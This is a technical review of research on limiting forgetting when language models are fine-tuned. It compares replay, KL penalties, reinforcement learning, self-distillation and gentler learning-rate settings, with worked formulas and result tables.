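In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the new task, so it doesn't rise when an old ability gets worse. Restricting the weights doesn't change this loss. Another approach is to let all the weights change but alter the training examples, either by adding old data or by choosing target answers closer to what the model would have written without fine-tuning.

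### Mixing in pretraining data

Replay means mixing older or general data into the fine-tuning data. If a share *p* of the training examples comes from the pretraining data, the average loss becomes

*L* = (1 − *p*) × *L*new + *p* × *L*old

A change that harms the model's predictions on general text now raises the loss, so training works against it.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models 1,500 times to find out how large *p* has to be (*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*). They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, 12 kinds of new text, training sets of 300,000 to 30 million tokens of that text, and values of *p* from 0 to 5%. They measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on pretraining text at the point where it best predicted unseen text of the new kind. Setting *p* to 1% was enough to prevent most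 of the forgetting, and it hardly affected the loss on the new text.

The following formula predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

rise in old loss = *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*) × *N*)^α + *E*

Here *D* is the number of new tokens, *N* is the number of weights, and the other constants depend on the kind of text. Replay appears only in the factor 1 + *Bp*, so according to the formula, replay protects a model as much as making the model 1 + *Bp* times larger. The table shows what the fitted constants imply for 1% replay.

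| New text | *B* | Equivalent increase in model size | Reduction in the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 92 times | 28 times |
| Program code | 1,512 | 16 times | 5.5 times |
| Scientific papers | 544 | 6.4 times | 4.0 times |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |

Replay helps most with text that is unlike the pretraining data. When the smallest model is fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of mathematics, the first term is about 1.8 without replay and 0.06 with it. The constant *E*, about 0.05 for every kind of text, remains even with a lot of replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to keeping the learning rate constant during fine-tuning, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering it at the end of pretraining.

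The absolute amounts are small too. One run reached its best point after only about 600,000 pretraining tokens. By this rule, the film website would need to add about 500 general passages to its 50,000 reviews. These passages should be varied, because a model that sees the same few many times starts to memorise them and gets worse at other general text.

The 1% rule is about average loss, and a small rise in the average could hide a large decline in one ability. It also comes from models pretrained on only 100 tokens per weight.

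### How far a model's outputs have moved

Without access to the pretraining data, one can replay text that the model writes itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the original model, let it generate text without a prompt, and add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

*L* = *L*new + λ × *L*replay

*L*replay can be the ordinary next-token loss on the generated text. It can also be the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's predictions, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

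KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) × ln(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)), summed over all outcomes *y*

It is zero if *P* and *Q* are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a letter can open in only two ways.

| | "Dear Sir" | "Good morning" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The order of the two models matters:

KL(original‖fine-tuned) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61

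KL(fine-tuned‖original) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64

As the fine-tuned model's probability of "Good morning" approaches zero, the first value grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 0.69. Penalizing the first value therefore works better to keep old outputs from disappearing, and Marek and colleagues use this penalty.

### Replaying the model's own text

In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues trained a model with two million weights to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add with a remainder. With ordinary training, learning each new task erased the model's ability to do the earlier ones. When the model also trained on examples of the earlier tasks generated by a frozen copy of itself, it could still do every task.

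Next they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. An instruction-tuned model is normally given a question, but when they gave it only the token that marks the start of a text, it produced passages like those in its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. With a KL penalty on such passages, the model learned Verilog and its scores on three tests of general and scientific knowledge barely fell.

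The KL penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data, but the next-token loss on that text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss trains the model to imitate unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its earlier predictions on that text. On the model's own text, the two have the same average gradient, but the next-token loss is noisier because it uses one sampled token, while the KL penalty uses the probabilities of all tokens.

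However, replay under the 1% rule may fail for small models with very long pretraining. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English with a little Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but a model with six million weights, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could not. They argue that the second model had no spare capacity. This may be another reason why long pretraining makes small models fragile, besides the curvature that Watts and colleagues measured.

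Most of these models had 46 million weights or fewer, and most experiments added only one new task. A KL penalty also constrains only the model's outputs, so hidden states can still change as long as later layers compensate.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less

Replay adds old data to the loss. Another approach changes the answers that the model learns for the new task. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody else wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the two losses are

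supervised: −log π(*y*|*x*), where *y* comes from the training data

reinforcement: −*A* × log π(*y*|*x*), where *y* comes from the model

Here π is the model's probability and *A* is positive for good answers and negative or zero for bad ones. Training on the current model's own outputs is called on-policy.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions, and choosing the right software tool for a request. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-task and old-task performance each method achieved. As the new score rose, old abilities stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

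The KL divergence KL(original‖fine-tuned), measured on the new task's questions, predicted forgetting very well in the small image classifier. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. A developer can measure it without any data on old abilities.

The classifier also allowed a test of cause and effect. It had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could do so by naming any digit of the right kind, so any even digit was a correct answer for a 4.

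| Answers | "4" | "8" | "7" | KL(new‖original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| The model's own right answers, rescaled | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Labels that always say "8" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Both new sets of answers are always right, but the labels in the last row lie much further from the original model. If *P* is the original model, *P*right is *P* restricted to right answers and rescaled, and *Q* is any set of answers that is always right, then

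KL(*Q*‖*P*) = KL(*Q*‖*P*right) + ln(1/probability that *P* is right)

The last term doesn't depend on *Q*, so the total is smallest when *Q* equals *P*right. Reinforcement learning moves the model toward exactly these answers, since it samples from the model and reinforces what is right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it ends at the always-right model closest to the original. (One condition is that any mixture of two possible models is also a possible model, which isn't generally true of neural networks.)

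They then worked out which labels would solve the task with the smallest KL divergence and fine-tuned a classifier on them. It forgot less than a classifier trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a classifier trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. So at least in this task, the amount of forgetting depended on the answers the model learned rather than on the algorithm.

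### On-policy data or KL divergence?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage in larger models. Its supervised models learned from correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the new task and "drop" is the average decline on other tasks, both in points. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

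| Model and new task | Supervised, gain | Supervised, drop | Reinforcement, gain | Reinforcement, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

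Chen and colleagues removed the differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning one at a time to see which one reduces forgetting. Removing their version's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer with others to the same question, learned less but mostly forgot as little. This left on-policy data, which the model generates itself during training, as the likely reason for the reduced forgetting. *RL's Razor* supports this explanation. Supervised training on the model's own fresh, correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

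New answers have to be generated during training. When Chen and colleagues had the original model generate all the answers beforehand, the model still forgot a lot during training. Generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data led to little or no forgetting and took much less computation than generating them at every step.

Chen and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. That figure understates the relationship because it pools three tasks with very different KL values. Supervised models had KL values of about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown, compared with 3 to 61 on the other two tasks, but they didn't forget correspondingly more. Within each task, the rank correlation across the six published combinations of model and method is 1.0 for instruction following, 0.66 for MMLU and 0.49 for Countdown.

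Pooling is only part of the explanation. Much of the remaining correlation comes from reinforcement learning having both low KL divergence and low forgetting. Chen and colleagues also trained each model on each task with two kinds of supervised data, one from the original model and one from the larger model, which gives six pairs of supervised models. In four of the six pairs, the model with the higher KL divergence had forgotten less. KL divergence therefore separates reinforcement learning from supervised training well, but it is a poor guide to which of two supervised models has forgotten more.

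### Learning from oneself with the answer in view

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but often only examples are available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method for on-policy training from examples. It relies on a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt.

1. The model, as the student, reads a question *x* and writes an answer *y* without seeing the example answer *c*.
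2. A second copy, the teacher, reads the question, the example answer, and an instruction to answer in its own words.
3. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way toward the student's.

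The loss used in the experiments is

*L* = average over *y* from the student of Σ KL(teacher(·|*x*, *c*, *y* so far)‖student(·|*x*, *y* so far))

where the sum runs over the positions in *y*. The published formula has the student and teacher the other way round, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that this order worked best.

Suppose the film website's model, the student, gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a sarcastic review. The teacher, which also receives the example answer, gives "positive" a probability of 0.1. Training moves the student's probability toward 0.1, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning would push it toward zero.

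The method depends on the teacher being correct and close to the original model. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone solved 42% of the problems and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher's score is less impressive because it had seen the answers, but the researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in each. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

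If the teacher is the best model within reach, self-distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a hidden reward. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the ideal result is

ideal model(*y*) ∝ current model(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*)/β)

Taking logarithms and putting the teacher in place of the ideal model gives, up to a constant,

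reward(*y*) = β × (log teacher(*y*) − log current model(*y*))

An answer gets a high reward if seeing the example makes that answer more likely. The derivation explains why the method should resemble reinforcement learning, but it assumes an ideal teacher, and the researchers could check that assumption only indirectly.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse self-distillation in their model with an old and a new kind of output, where supervised fine-tuning pushes the old kind's probability toward zero. In self-distillation, the language model is its own teacher, so the teacher may still give the old kind some probability, which the student is then trained to match. But the teacher changes with the student, so if each example slightly lowers the old kind's probability, the decreases could add up over many steps.

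### What self-distillation achieved

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use and medical questions. Self-distillation gave higher scores on the new tasks than supervised fine-tuning and was the only method they tried that didn't significantly reduce the model's existing abilities. When they trained one model on the three tasks in a row, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with supervised fine-tuning.

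The model also learned facts about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. After self-distillation, 89% of its answers were correct in every detail, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required combining the facts, such as which countries needed international aid, the scores were 98% and 80%, respectively.

In another experiment, a model trained to reason at length learned from medical answers that contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. Self-distillation instead raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses by only 9%. The short examples seem to have taught the supervised model to reason less, which needn't involve any loss of medical knowledge.

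To check whether the gains came from the teacher alone, the researchers had it write the answers in advance and trained the student on them. This worked better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than correcting the student's own attempts.

The method needs a capable model. On chemistry, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. It took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. The student model sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although the student was given no text to refer to. The method also had difficulty teaching a model a very different style, such as reasoning step by step when it hadn't done so before.

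### Where self-distillation fails

A method similar to SDFT can cause much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher sees feedback or a solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. In the first stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 44.7%. After the final stage, the SDPO model's accuracy on competition mathematics had fallen to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, down from 48.9% in the original model. The model trained with reinforcement learning finished with higher accuracy than the original in every category.

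When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which the student copies the teacher's mistakes and the teacher then picks them up from the student. A frozen teacher avoids the loop but becomes outdated. When the model was trained only on mathematics, updating the teacher only once every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

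Feedback on every token also makes the student copy features of the teacher's output that are unrelated to correctness. Training the student to imitate the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed form, but hurt in mathematics and science, where it is long and contains false starts.

Both methods in this comparison are on-policy, so on-policy data can't be enough to prevent forgetting. The result applies to SDPO, and SDFT might do better on the same four tasks, but it has the same kind of loop between student and teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that SDFT favours learning over retention as strongly as the method allows, because it treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete target. Its proposed alternative can limit how much the student adopts from the teacher.

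### Lower learning rates and smaller batches

The comparisons that favour on-policy training may have used supervised fine-tuning badly. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Old abilities" is the average of six tests, including the two in the last columns.

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Old abilities | Following instructions | MMLU |
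|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| Supervised | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 70.5 |
| Supervised | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 71.6 |

The gentler supervised run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, tool use, but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. Choosing between the two supervised runs by tool-use score alone would have meant picking the one that forgot far more.

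Joshi and colleagues don't explain why the gentler run forgets less, but one possible reason is that steady pushes add up over many steps while noise partly cancels out. With batches a quarter of the size, the model takes four times as many steps over the same data. At a fifth of the learning rate, a steady push can therefore move a weight 4/5 as far, which is nearly enough to learn the same task, while random steps move it only (√4)/5, or 40%, as far. Rofin and colleagues' finding that larger steps rotate the hidden states more for the same progress could also explain the difference. Nobody has tested which explanation is right here.

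Joshi and colleagues also repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the change in points on the new task and on the old ones. The standard settings for supervised fine-tuning follow Chen and colleagues' released training script.

| Model and new task | Standard supervised, new | Standard supervised, old | Gentler supervised, new | Gentler supervised, old | Reinforcement, new | Reinforcement, old |
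|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 | +21.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 | +8.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 | +21.6 | −0.3 |

Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in every case. In the first row, supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as reinforcement learning on both the new and old tasks. In the other three rows, reinforcement learning still had the higher combined change across new and old tasks, although two of those leads are small.

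Much of the apparent forgetting at high learning rates may also be a change in how the model writes its answers. At the highest rate, scores on tests that require a written answer, such as programming and mathematics, fell by 20 to 49 points on average, while scores on tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8. A model that had lost most of its knowledge should have done badly on both.

### Choosing a run by gain and retention

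Developers usually train a model with several settings and keep the run that does best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead choose the run with the highest

*U* = (change on the new task) + (average change in old abilities)

They calculate *U* on one set of questions and report the results on another if there are enough questions. Here are three invented runs, in points.

| Run | New task | Old abilities | *U* |
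|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | +26 | −11 | 15 |
| Medium learning rate | +25 | −2 | 23 |
| Low learning rate | +14 | −0.5 | 13.5 |

The usual rule picks the high learning rate, which gains one extra point on the new task but loses nine points elsewhere. The joint rule picks the medium rate. Joshi and colleagues also use a second rule, which picks the rate with the largest gain that keeps forgetting within a set limit. With a limit of one point, that rule picks the low rate.

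Adding the two changes gives them equal weight, which may not be what a developer wants. The score for old abilities is an average over nine categories, so a 9-point fall in one of them, such as refusing harmful requests, lowers *U* by only one point. The supervised run selected by this rule for questions from the American bar exam had lost about 23 points on following instructions and 19 on mathematics.

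When Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for both methods by *U*, the results were as follows.

| New task | Supervised, gain | Supervised, drop | SDFT, gain | SDFT, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods are close on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. It also kept old abilities over a wider range of learning rates, so a poorly chosen rate does less harm. SDFT still needs the joint rule, because choosing its settings by the new task alone gained 0.1 points on the bar exam and lost another 3.1 elsewhere.

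Testing nine categories for every run takes a lot of compute. A set of three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine. A search that tried lower learning rates whenever old abilities fell by more than two points needed 4 runs instead of 21, and lowered *U* by at most 2.7 points. Measures that need no old data would take even less compute, but neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs with severe forgetting.

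### What the on-policy dispute has settled

On-policy training forgets less than supervised fine-tuning at commonly used settings, largely because it trains on fresh answers from the model itself. But Joshi and colleagues have shown that supervised fine-tuning can retain nearly everything on several of the same tasks, so on-policy data isn't necessary to limit forgetting. *RL's Razor* had already shown this for a small classifier by training it on the labels with the smallest KL divergence.

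Badly chosen settings don't explain all of the evidence. *RL's Razor* compared the best results from dozens of settings for each method, and Joshi and colleagues didn't repeat its experiments. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate when they trained models on the original model's own answers. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models learned less, even with more passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that gentle supervised fine-tuning of the 1-billion-weight Llama on MMLU produced smaller gains and more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

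The two sides may be describing the same thing. If the gentler supervised runs also stayed closer to the original model's outputs, KL divergence would explain why they forgot less, as it is supposed to for reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights moved but not the KL divergence on the new task. Measuring it in their supervised runs would be a good test, because Chen and colleagues found KL divergence least reliable when they compared one supervised model with another.
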